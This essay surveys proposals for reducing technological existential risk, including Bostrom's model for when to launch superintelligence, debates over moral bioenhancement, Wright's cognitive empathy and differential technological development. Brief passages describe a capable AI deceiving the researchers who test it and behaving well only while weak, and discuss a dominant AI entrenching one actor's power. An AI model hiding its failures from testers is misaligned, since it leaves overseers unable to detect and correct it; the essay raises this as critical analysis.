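In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation may kill the patient, but if it succeeds it brings many years of better health. He argues that humanity is in the patient's position because about 170,000 people die every day and, without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die within decades. Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he thinks this is wrong because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

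His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would develop rejuvenation medicine, and that everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

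(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for a change in how good life is as well as how long it lasts. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life before and after. A person with a constant death rate *m* can expect 1/*m* more years, so the value of not launching is *q*₀/*m*₀ and the value of launching is (1 − *x*)·*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

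*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀)

If life were equally good before and after the launch, this would give the same limit of 97 per cent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent.

Bostrom does not recommend gambling at those odds, because developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. He therefore adds a second model, in which the AI risk falls by a fixed proportion each year and the launch can happen at any time. These are some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

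| Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk now 20% | AI risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 10 months | 1 year |

The waits are longest in the middle rows, where safety research progresses at a moderate rate. When research makes little progress, people die during the wait and the survivors gain almost nothing from it. A long wait is also unnecessary when progress is very fast, because research that removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk each year eliminates 99 per cent of it in two years. Even at moderate rates, a long wait is best only when the risk is high.

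These results depend on how people value the future. If the risk is 50 per cent and never falls, counting each year's benefits as worth 3 per cent less than the previous year's changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again.

In the earlier calculation, with an AI risk of 20 per cent falling by a tenth each year, the best wait was nineteen years, which left a risk of under 3 per cent. For the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's model gives a best wait of eight months, which by his formula would leave a risk of about 19 per cent. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the two calculations count different harms against waiting. The earlier one used a 0.3 per cent yearly chance that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe, while Bostrom uses the 2.5 per cent yearly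 chance that an average person will die of any cause.

### Counting only people who exist

Bostrom can treat those two losses alike because he takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view would also count future generations who might exist. On his model, a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen 19 per cent of the population. Many people would think the first much worse, because after the second the survivors could still have children and rebuild.

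He leaves the impersonal analysis for later and says in an introductory note that it "might never get done". He also cites his 2003 paper, in which he showed that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk. His 2026 thresholds leave out the loss of humanity's future, which is most of what makes an existential catastrophe different from other disasters.

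In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the framework settles the answer in advance. If only living people matter, and only AI can make their lives very long, the reader argued, then of course humanity should gamble almost everything on AI. The reader also pointed out that living people do care what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and so worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future.

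That argument is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it is a weak reason to act on the result. A government can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether future people exist.

Another reader said that a patient agrees to surgery, whereas here a planner would decide for everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests also differ. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. If a government gave extra weight to the worst off, the best wait would be even shorter. He allows that an old person may prefer a later date for the sake of a grandchild, but notes that younger people may also prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents.

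### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Developers cannot launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom's more detailed model has two stages. The first lasts until they can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The second is a deliberate pause between having such a system and fully deploying it.

Bostrom expects researchers to make only moderate progress on safety in the first stage, because they will be working on weaker systems that may differ from the eventual superintelligence. Once they have the superintelligence itself, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. He suggests that progress would then be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, slower for several more years, and very slow after that. A pause is therefore most valuable at the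 start of the second stage, and in most of his scenarios the best length is between a few months and a few years. In some, it is also best to hurry through the first stage to reach that productive period sooner. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this combination of building the system quickly and then pausing once it exists.

The advice depends on the burst of progress at the end. If a capable system could deceive the researchers studying it, they might learn less from it than from a weaker one that couldn't hide anything. A fast approach would then have used up time without adding much safety. Bostrom's model of safety testing shows how much uncertainty could remain even without deception. In the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 95 per cent risk would fail again and again, but one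 with a 20 per cent risk would usually pass, so the tests could hardly distinguish it from one with a 10 per cent risk. Bostrom still finds the tests useful, because developers can launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, provided they are willing to act on the results.

A pause could also make matters worse, and he lists more than a dozen ways. If governments impose it too early, it may achieve little, and people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security could turn civilian research into military research. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. The authority that enforces a worldwide ban might become oppressive. And a temporary pause might never end, since the people in charge at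 each deadline could have their own reasons to extend it.

He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that present leads are only a few months, which would limit how long the pause could last. His argument lists possibilities without giving evidence of how often pauses go wrong, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

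### What if AI brings the other dangers forward?

AI could help people make weapons long before it could protect anyone from them. The argument from order leaves this out by treating superintelligence and the technologies it might control as separate developments. Nielsen (2024) argues more generally in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that rapid AI progress could bring.

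Trying to build superintelligence before a dangerous technology arrives could make that technology arrive first. Suppose a civilisation-ending pathogen would take thirty years to develop without AI, and developers could build a superintelligence in twenty. If the AI systems they have by year fifteen are good enough to design the pathogen, it would arrive five years before the superintelligence that could contain it.

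Bostrom accepts that systems just short of AGI could spread the means to make bioweapons or help to start a major war. He argues that people should pass through the period when such systems are the most advanced quickly, and he counts this as a reason for shorter pauses. This is reasonable once the period has begun, since stopping there would leave people exposed to these weapons without superintelligence to protect them. It is a much less persuasive reason to enter the period sooner. Developers could also reduce the danger by restricting what their systems will do for users, and governments could strengthen defences against disease beforehand.

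### What if AI is the greatest danger?

Ord estimates that AI is the largest single risk of the century, even assuming that people work hard to reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity. If they are right, building it first to protect us from other dangers would almost certainly kill us.

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that this fear rests on a confusion. A superintelligence that wanted to exterminate humanity might be able to, but it doesn't follow that AI research is likely to produce one with that aim. Agar admits that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but he distinguishes between unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve and those that they can't. In 2016 no electric car could travel 600 kilometres on one charge, but engineers knew roughly how to make one that could,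 whereas nobody knows even roughly how to bring back a live Tyrannosaurus. He places the control of AI in the first group and concludes that delaying AI would delay the solution.

Agar's main reason is that machines would become capable of independent action only gradually, which he thought gave people ample protection. IBM's Watson computer, which beat champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Developers have since built AI agents that make plans and carry them out, so the gap he relied on between existing machines and independent action has shrunk, whether or not people can trust the present systems.

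The comparison with batteries also has a weakness. When a battery fails, the car stops, and the engineer knows that the problem remains. Yampolskiy argues that a system that behaved well only while it was weak would give no such signal. Agar's optimism is best supported for failures that developers can see and correct. To extend it to hidden failures, he would need a further reason to think that developers would discover them in time.

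### Who would control the winner?

A superintelligence able to stop anyone on Earth from making a pathogen could probably stop them from doing many other things too. The AI-first strategy might keep dangerous weapons from many people, but it would give one company or government more power than anybody has ever had, and alignment would not help if that actor had bad aims.

The leading developer might also pull far ahead. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a forum summary of Ord's views, explains that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if the leader's AI begins to improve itself, the leader could soon be many years ahead, measured at the earlier rate of progress.

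McAleese thinks a dominant first system, if aligned, could prevent anyone from launching a misaligned one later. But its dominance would also let a bad ruler prevent any correction. Some of Bostrom's readers thought the powerful would align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. One replied that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better, and that the rich might be generous if it cost them little. Others answered that people also enjoy dominating one another, and that the powerless could not resist cruel masters.

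Bostrom's formula handles this possibility badly. If life after the launch were only a tenth as good as it is now, the formula would still justify launching at a 71 per cent risk of extinction, because the poor life would last for 1,400 years. It can't represent a life worse than death, since both quality weights have to be positive. Bostrom treats the broader question of who would gain from AGI as outside the paper's scope. A supporter of the AI-first strategy could answer by requiring institutions that share control of the system before anyone launches it. That would be a real improvement, but setting up those institutions would take much of the wisdom that the strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

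### How much depends on living longer

The 97 per cent threshold comes almost entirely from the assumption about rejuvenation. If a successful launch raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, with no change in its quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If it changed neither the length nor the quality of life, no risk would be acceptable. Bostrom points out that 33 per cent is still high, and that a better quality of life would raise it. If life were twice as good, the highest acceptable risk in the 60-year case would be 67 per cent.

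The economist Charles Jones found a similar pattern with a different model, which *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post about his work, describes. In the model, people can switch on an AI that raises economic growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction, and they must decide how long to run it. According to Bostrom's summary, people should accept much more total risk if the AI also reduces mortality. Extra wealth alone justifies less risk, especially if each further gain in income adds little to their welfare.

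However, people may be able to live longer without superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom had treated medical progress without AGI as a side case instead of estimating its likelihood and including it in the main analysis. Bostrom does model a sudden fall in death rates before the launch, and finds that it lengthens the best pause, sometimes greatly if people also value the distant future highly. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies at low temperature for later revival, would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, though he noted that longevity research has been slow.

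Bostrom's own example shows how much longevity medicine could change the preferred date for launching AGI. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. They might then prefer to launch AGI in fifty years' time, when it would be much safer, because most of them could still expect to be alive. Their risk of dying during those fifty years would be lower than the risk over ten years at present death rates. Someone who shares all of Bostrom's values could therefore choose to speed up longevity medicine and develop superintelligence more slowly.

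## The case for moral development first

An aligned superintelligence would pursue the aims of the people who controlled it. If they were vindictive, it would make them better at revenge. Those who put moral development first apply this reasoning to every technology. They argue that people use technologies to serve the motives they already have, so no order of developing those technologies is safe while those motives stay the same.

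Stated that strongly, the thesis is false. A government that puts electronic locks on its warheads before a rogue officer tries to fire one is safer than if it adds them afterwards, even though the officer's morals are the same in both cases. A more defensible version is that someone has to control every safeguard, including the codes to those locks, and improving the safeguard can't make that person trustworthy.

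### A biomedical remedy

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper and their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* that humanity should look for biomedical ways to improve people's morals. They think human moral psychology suits the small groups in which it evolved, where everyone knew each other and simple tools affected only the immediate surroundings. People therefore care most about relatives and members of their own group, and much less about strangers or distant generations. Meanwhile, perhaps millions of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century.

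Their first premise is that harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The philosopher John Harris had called the premise "manifestly absurd". His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in December 2009 overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. Harris adds that giving 32 children a polio vaccine takes about as long as shooting 32 people. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer, unlike a killer, has to wait for a threat. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, but someone who released a modified virus at the major airports could kill as many people as the campaign saved, in much less time.

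They also argue that killing a woman removes all the good in her future, while saving her life supplies only one of the countless conditions she needs to enjoy it. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a benefit, which compares what happens after an act with what would have happened without it. By that definition, someone who saves a woman from drowning gives her all the good in her future, which is the same good a murderer would have taken from her.

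The best argument for putting moral development first is that attempts to destroy the world can be repeated, and only one has to succeed. Harris says that killing the owner of a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as the owner could have destroyed it. But the world is then safe only until the next attempt.

The second danger they identify is *cognitive enhancement*, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other methods to improve thinking. It would speed up science and put powerful weapons within reach of more people, including some who would want to use them. Persson and Savulescu therefore propose *moral bioenhancement*, the use of pharmaceutical, neurological or genetic methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In the 2008 paper, they said that such treatments should be compulsory if they are safe and effective.

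Persson and Savulescu doubt that education is enough, because people often know what is right and still don't do it. Someone may know that racism rests on false beliefs and still react to foreigners with fear. They think biological treatments could help, because identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice and women seem on average to have more empathy than men. They suggest making men in general more like the men who already resemble women in empathy and aggression. But a trait's having a biological basis doesn't mean anyone can safely adjust it. They admit that such treatments are not imminent and may take too long to find.

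The treatment could lower risk in two ways. It could make the few people who want mass destruction less likely to want it, but only if it reached them. It could also make ordinary citizens more willing to make sacrifices for strangers, for example by voting for limits on carbon emissions, and treating a majority might be enough for that. *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, a later paper by Persson and Savulescu, discusses an objection from Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, who point out that humans can already care about those outside their own group. Their objection matters more for the second way than the first. If people's concern widens under the right social conditions, governments could create those conditions without drugs, but a few people might still want mass destruction.

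Harris thinks stupidity and negligence are at least as dangerous as malice. He suggests that cognitive enhancement might reduce the number of "global village idiots" that the astronomer Martin Rees warned of. Persson and Savulescu answer that they called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient.

Harris took Persson and Savulescu to want cognitive enhancement put on hold, and he objected that people would die in the meantime of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that the delay would also threaten research into moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want a halt. They would let science speed up and direct some research towards moral enhancement. That is a sensible policy, but it gives moral enhancement priority without ensuring that it arrives first.

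### Wright and the view from elsewhere

The journalist Robert Wright begins with what governments need to do about AI and works back to the state of mind they would need to do it. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss Wright's book *The God Test*, published that year. The title refers mainly to the kind of test a god sets in the Bible, where salvation is possible but people have to improve first.

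Wright argues that AI could help someone make a bioweapon, or a hacking system that spreads across borders. A government can't protect its citizens from these by regulating only its own companies, so it has to know that nobody abroad is building certain systems. He thinks this is harder to check than nuclear arms, so countries would need both formal monitoring and what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge they gain of each other when they are on good terms and fully engaged. The rivalry between the United States and China makes that difficult. It could also lead to an attack, because if both countries believe, even wrongly, that the first superintelligence will bring total dominance, whichever is slightly behind has a reason to strike before the other finishes.

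Wright blames much of the hostility on a "psychology of tribalism", the evolved biases that lead people to think their own side is right. His remedy is *cognitive empathy*, or understanding how things look to someone else without necessarily sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. He has mostly used mindfulness meditation to develop it, though he says there are other ways. He asks Americans who fear Chinese dominance to imagine a Martian deciding which country should control the most powerful AI. By his account, China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has done so, on average, at least once per president. He concludes only that the American view isn't self-evident, not that China should have the power.

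Leaders, officials and voters in rival countries would have to change. Wright thinks that if they judged each other more accurately, they would have fewer conflicts and could agree on rules for AI. He also wants AI to advance more slowly while societies adapt. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects an "earthquake" in economic, political and family life. He prefers "global governance" to "world government" because he wants power to stay as decentralised as possible, and a worldwide tyranny would have no competitors.

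This proposal is about judgement more than kindness, and it works best where rivals misread each other. If each country arms because it wrongly thinks the other plans to attack, better understanding removes the reason to arm. But in Bostrom's "safe first strike" case, two leaders could understand each other perfectly and both still have a reason to strike. Rozenshtein raises a similar doubt. He says even the fiercest China hawk would like to cooperate, so the question is whether institutions can make cooperation safe. Wright answers that people have to change before they will build such institutions.

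Wright's optimism about cooperation is much older than his concern about AI. In a review, Scialabba (2026) traces it to Wright's 1999 book *Nonzero*, which argued that evolution produces more complex societies and that these favour strategies that benefit everyone involved. Such a long trend could still include a disastrous century. Publishers Weekly's review of *The God Test* calls the book "intriguing but unconvincing".

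### Growing up as a culture

Other writers hope to change what a whole society notices and values. In Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman compares humanity to a 16-year-old with a new licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari. He has asked hundreds of people to estimate, to the nearest power of ten, how many years nuclear deterrence will last. Nearly all thought ten years too short and a thousand too long. That leaves a hundred years, or a risk of roughly 1 per cent a year. At that rate, a child born today would have less than an even chance of living out a normal life without a nuclear war. This is weak evidence about the risk, because a person with no idea would probably also pick the middle figure.

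The short essay *Wisdom Gap* (Stanford Magazine, 2012) uses the same Ferrari analogy and describes how a change in awareness might spread. For 99.9 per cent of human history, people could wait for a disaster before correcting a mistake, so they still trust trial and error. If they recognised that the nuclear risk is unacceptable, they would ask how they got into such a mess and what else they were neglecting. Efforts against nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change would then support each other instead of competing for money.

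As evidence that people can change, Hellman cites his own marriage, which he and his wife saved when they were close to divorce, and the many countries that abolished slavery and established universal suffrage. The marriage shows what two willing people can do, which is little help with an unwilling rival. The history is better evidence, because reformers succeeded without first persuading every slave owner.

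An essay from the Consilience Project criticises the usual idea of progress, using leaded petrol as an example. In 1921, the chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. The engines ran better, but the exhaust spread a poison that harms children's brains, and the last country to ban the fuel for cars did so only in 2021. The essay calls this kind of progress "immature" because people count the intended benefit and ignore the *externalities*, the harms to other people. It argues that to count as progress, a change must "systematically identify and internalize its externalities as far as reasonably possible". Nuclear weapons are another example, since governments built them to solve the problem of a world war and made the world more precarious.

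Moral development would change inventors, investors and the officials who decide what to measure. The risk would fall because they would look for side effects, and plan to resolve them, before releasing a product. That would help with accidents and pollution but hardly at all with deliberate attacks, because a terrorist who releases a pathogen intends the deaths it causes.

The essay's own evidence also suggests that immaturity is only part of the problem. According to the essay, many manufacturers knew their products were harmful and either did nothing or hid the evidence. They already had the wider view but profited by ignoring it. A company that paid for all its side effects could lose customers to one that didn't, so the mature idea of progress needs laws to support it.

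### Virtues that belong to humanity

Ord describes humanity as if it were a person with character traits. A typical species lasts about a million years, so humanity, at 200,000 years old, is roughly an adolescent. On that scale, a four-year election cycle lasts a few hours, and a politician who thinks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. Ord calls these traits *civilisational virtues and vices*. He thinks humanity is imprudent and impatient, and needs prudence, patience and wisdom to survive.

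A group can lack a virtue that its members have. Suppose every member of a parliament cares about the next century, but each will lose their seat if taxes rise before the next election. The parliament will act impatiently despite its members' patience. Training them in patience would help little, but a fund they could not raid before an election might help a lot. Conversely, a society of impatient people can keep a long-term promise if breaking it is difficult enough.

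So the change Ord wants could occur mainly in laws, budgets and international commitments, even if individuals stayed much the same. It would lower risk by making humanity deal with dangerous technologies in time and then bind itself to keep the danger down. His hope requires the risk to stay low for a very long time once humanity has become prudent, and Thorstad questions this part of the time-of-perils hypothesis. Humanity also differs from the adolescent in the metaphor because it has nearly two hundred governments, and each may learn something different from the same fright.

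### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's main objection to moral bioenhancement comes from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people couldn't choose wrong, choosing right would no longer be a virtue. He would rather give people reasons not to do wrong than make wrongdoing impossible.

Persson and Savulescu reply that the most decent people alive already find some acts psychologically impossible, and nobody thinks they are less free because of it. They also argue that if freedom is compatible with our choices being fully determined, a stronger motive to do right doesn't remove it, and if freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, no treatment can work completely on a free person. The second half of this argument is weaker, because a drug could reduce that freedom without eliminating it.

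Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, test this objection with an extreme case, the *God Machine*, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, it changes that person's mind without their noticing, but it doesn't prevent petty theft. A person who never considers murder never triggers it, so her decisions are as much her own as before. Harris discussed a simpler case, a mechanism in one person's brain that would block any immoral decision. He compared it to a room that you don't know is locked, and said you would not be free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who decides to stay in the room still stays freely.

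Harris finds the machine "horrific" and asks who would regulate it. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, though some acts would stay forbidden forever, and the machine would stop any member who tried to remove them from the list. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a better objection in *Better living through chemistry*. He takes freedom to mean *non-domination*, the absence of anyone with arbitrary power over you, so a slave is unfree even if the master never gives an order. People under the God Machine are likewise unfree even if it never acts, because somebody designed it and could have designed it differently. Sparrow also thinks people would be much more likely to use such technology for ill than for good.

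His version, unlike Harris's, doesn't require us to value a murderer's chance to murder. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that Harris still has to explain why this freedom matters more than the good of people acting morally. A murder victim loses all her freedom along with her life. Harris says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, but a policy based on that preference would also risk the lives of people who would choose survival.

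Both objections are weak against meditation classes, school lessons or a drug that adults take voluntarily, but serious against compulsory treatment, which Persson and Savulescu's argument seems to require. Sparrow observes in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that the treatment would have to cover the whole society to work as its supporters promise.

### Who improves the improvers?

Russell joked that physiologists would have to take the benevolence drug before they could trust themselves with it. The modern form of his point is called the bootstrapping problem, which Andersson (2014) presents as a dilemma in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*. If people design the programme before they improve, their moral defects will affect the design. If they start the treatment before designing any rules, a defective institution will still have to supervise it. And if people are good enough to design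 and supervise the programme well, they don't need the treatment.

In a comment on the essay, a reader named Owen replied that the argument would rule out moral education too, since parents and teachers also have defects. He thought "bad" was the wrong word, because people may judge well most of the time and occasionally fail catastrophically. If so, they can use their usually reliable judgement to plan improvements. Andersson agreed about education but thought it less risky. He also thought the defects were systematic, because a racist is racist most of the time rather than by occasional mistake.

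Suppose eleven people vote on a moral question, and each has a 75 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time, so imperfect people can design something better than any of them would alone. If they share a bias, they will all be wrong together, and adding more voters won't help. Persson and Savulescu argue that people do share a bias, towards the near and the few. The more accurate this diagnosis is, the harder their remedy is to design. A committee might include members from different groups so that their loyalties conflict, but it can't include people who haven't been born yet.

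The problem is least severe when people can take small steps and reverse them. For example, a school can drop a course that makes its pupils intolerant. A worldwide genetic programme would be far harder to undo, and the people it had altered would be the ones judging its results.

Getting people to adopt a therapy may be easier than designing one. Another reader imagined an effective therapy that most people think they don't need. Police forces, hospitals and banks prefer to hire people who have had it, so ambitious people take it to advance their careers. As more of them do, going without it looks suspicious, and the therapy spreads without compulsion. Somebody objected that employers want loyalty and some electorates want patriots, which may conflict with concern for everyone else. The market would then spread whatever trait employers paid for. The scenario also might not reach a recluse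 with a home laboratory, who isn't looking for a job with these employers.

### Improvement by whose standard?

Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, finds extreme polarisation and no consensus on any relevant aspect of the subject. One way to reduce the disagreement is to set a more modest goal. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, counts a change as moral enhancement if we can expect it to leave someone with better motives than before. He doesn't try to list all the good motives. According to Harris, Douglas names two emotions that people would often be better without: a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression.

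Harris objects that prejudice usually contains false beliefs, which education can correct, whereas a fear of spiders is a simple reflex. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he also holds that some hostile feelings are part of morality, since a person who felt no aversion to a torturer would be morally lacking. Harris doubts that any drug could weaken the wrong aversions without also weakening the right ones. Persson and Savulescu accept that some anger is necessary, provided it is proportionate to the offence and directed at the right person.

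Stronger motivation can also do harm if it serves bad beliefs. For example, someone who thinks the world would be better without humans is more dangerous if he is motivated to act on that belief. Persson and Savulescu answer that they want people to feel more sympathy when there are reasons for it, guided by sound judgement. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, draws the same distinction between improving morality and making people more motivated to be moral. If moral enhancement needs both, a drug that increases sympathy would provide at most half of what is needed.

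Moral disagreement is a smaller obstacle to preventing mass murder than to settling policy. People with very different moral theories can agree that fewer people should want to release a plague, even if they disagree about who should pay for climate change. One of Andersson's readers suggested that India tends to see climate change as a matter of colonial injustice and the United States sees it as a matter of pollution costs, so making both more morally sensitive might deepen the quarrel. He preferred to build institutions in which people can work around their differences, and cited the eradication of smallpox as an example.

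### Kindness among cheats

If most people became more trusting, the few who stayed dishonest would find cheating easier. Persson and Savulescu mention the hormone oxytocin as a candidate. Andersson notes that it is supposed to increase trust, but he doubts that this is relevant to the problem. An arms inspector who trusted everyone would do harm, because her reports would reassure people who ought to worry. The same danger exists between states if one country's citizens become gentler and its rival's do not.

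Persson and Savulescu can reply that they want to strengthen justice along with altruism. A just person resents cheats and is willing to punish them, so a society of such people need not be easy to exploit. This defence works only if people can identify the cheats, which takes judgement and information that no moral drug supplies. Timing is another problem if treatment starts with volunteers, because they will probably be the most conscientious people, and for years they will have to compete for power with rivals who declined it.

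Wright's proposal is less exposed to this danger because it doesn't ask anyone to trust a rival. A negotiator can understand exactly why the other government is afraid and still insist on inspections. But cognitive empathy can also make a bad person more effective, since a swindler needs to know how things look to his victim. It is safest in people who already want to avoid a war.

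## The case for slowing or steering technology

Moral improvement may take generations, and developers may need longer to align a superintelligence than competition allows. A third group of writers therefore wants to slow the most dangerous technologies, or at least make sure that protections are in place before the dangers arise.

### Protection before danger

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom used the name *differential technological development* for the policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This policy can help even if people will eventually build everything that can be built, because the order in which they build things determines how long they face a danger without a defence.

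Suppose engineers will learn to make a devastating pathogen in ten years and a reliable defence against it in twenty. While only the pathogen exists, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody releases it. Over the ten unprotected years, the chance of a release is about 18 per cent. If governments delay the pathogen by four years and bring the defence forward by four, both technologies still arrive, but the unprotected period lasts two years and the chance of a release falls to about 4 per cent.

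Bostrom admits that the policy fails where destructive technology still has the advantage at technological maturity, when people have developed nearly everything that is possible. He thinks nuclear weapons may be such a case. He writes that if no protective technology is possible and nobody forgets how to make the weapon, the world becomes permanently vulnerable. In the example, the chance of a release in the century after the pathogen arrives would be about 87 per cent, whether it arrived in year ten or year fourteen. The delay would still give people four more safe years, and time to build the policing and global governance that he thinks such a world would need.

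Governments can also restrict access to a technology without holding back the science. Bostrom suggests they could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than let anybody buy a machine that makes it. They could also check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and license amateur biologists. Researchers could continue most of their work, but fewer people could make a pathogen unobserved. Bostrom calls this partial protection, because each measure works only against a limited set of possible weapons.

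Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, focuses on the protective half of the policy. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he calls his approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, and his examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He prefers defences that people can use without relying on a central authority, because a body strong enough to stop every dangerous project might become a danger itself.

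The main advantage of defensive acceleration is that it doesn't depend on worldwide agreement. Good air filters make a hospital safer even if no other country installs them. But a defence that takes fifteen years to develop is too late for a weapon that takes ten, and some defences help an attacker. For example, a missile shield might be too weak to stop a full attack but strong enough to stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first. Such a shield would make it safer for its owner to strike first, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" case.

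### Steering ideas as well as machines

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, applied the same thinking to knowledge. Muehlhauser defined *differential intellectual progress* as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". In AI, this means safety work should advance faster than capability work.

Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is preventing suffering, takes the idea further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He would promote social science, philosophy and institutions for cooperation, and he suspects that faster technology is harmful on the whole, with many exceptions. He imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing so quickly that they were about to build general AI. He thinks their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but not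 enough to match the wisdom that people actually gained over the centuries that followed.

Critics can reply that economic growth makes societies more democratic, more tolerant and more interested in the long term. Tomasik accepts that a richer world is likely to be more reflective, but he argues that the key measure is how much wisdom people gain for each step of growth. If powerful AI arrives when the world economy has doubled, it will arrive in about ten years at 7 per cent growth and twenty at 3.5 per cent. If the faster economy trains 100 arms inspectors a year, it will have 1,000 when AI arrives. The slower economy will have more if it trains over 50 a year. Slower growth can therefore leave people better prepared even if they learn less each year.

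This result depends on AI arriving when society reaches a particular level of wealth, and Tomasik cites several reasons to doubt the result. AI research may have little to do with general growth. A slowdown could also cause a war or an arms race, which would reduce growth and speed up military research. And when an economy stagnates, people may think they can gain only at each other's expense. Tomasik finds the overall effect of growth unclear, so his essay supports favouring particular subjects more than it supports slowing the whole economy.

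### What a delay is for

Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the question about slowing AI was always what people would do with the extra time. They might want it for safety research, building institutions or moral change, which need delays of very different lengths.

Safety research needs the shortest delay. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent. He writes that studying alignment in those models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas present models are an almost endless source of insight. Bostrom's timing model similarly supports a pause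 of months or a few years once a capable system exists.

Institutions move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A legislature might pass a law within a year or two, but a treaty with inspections could take much longer, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

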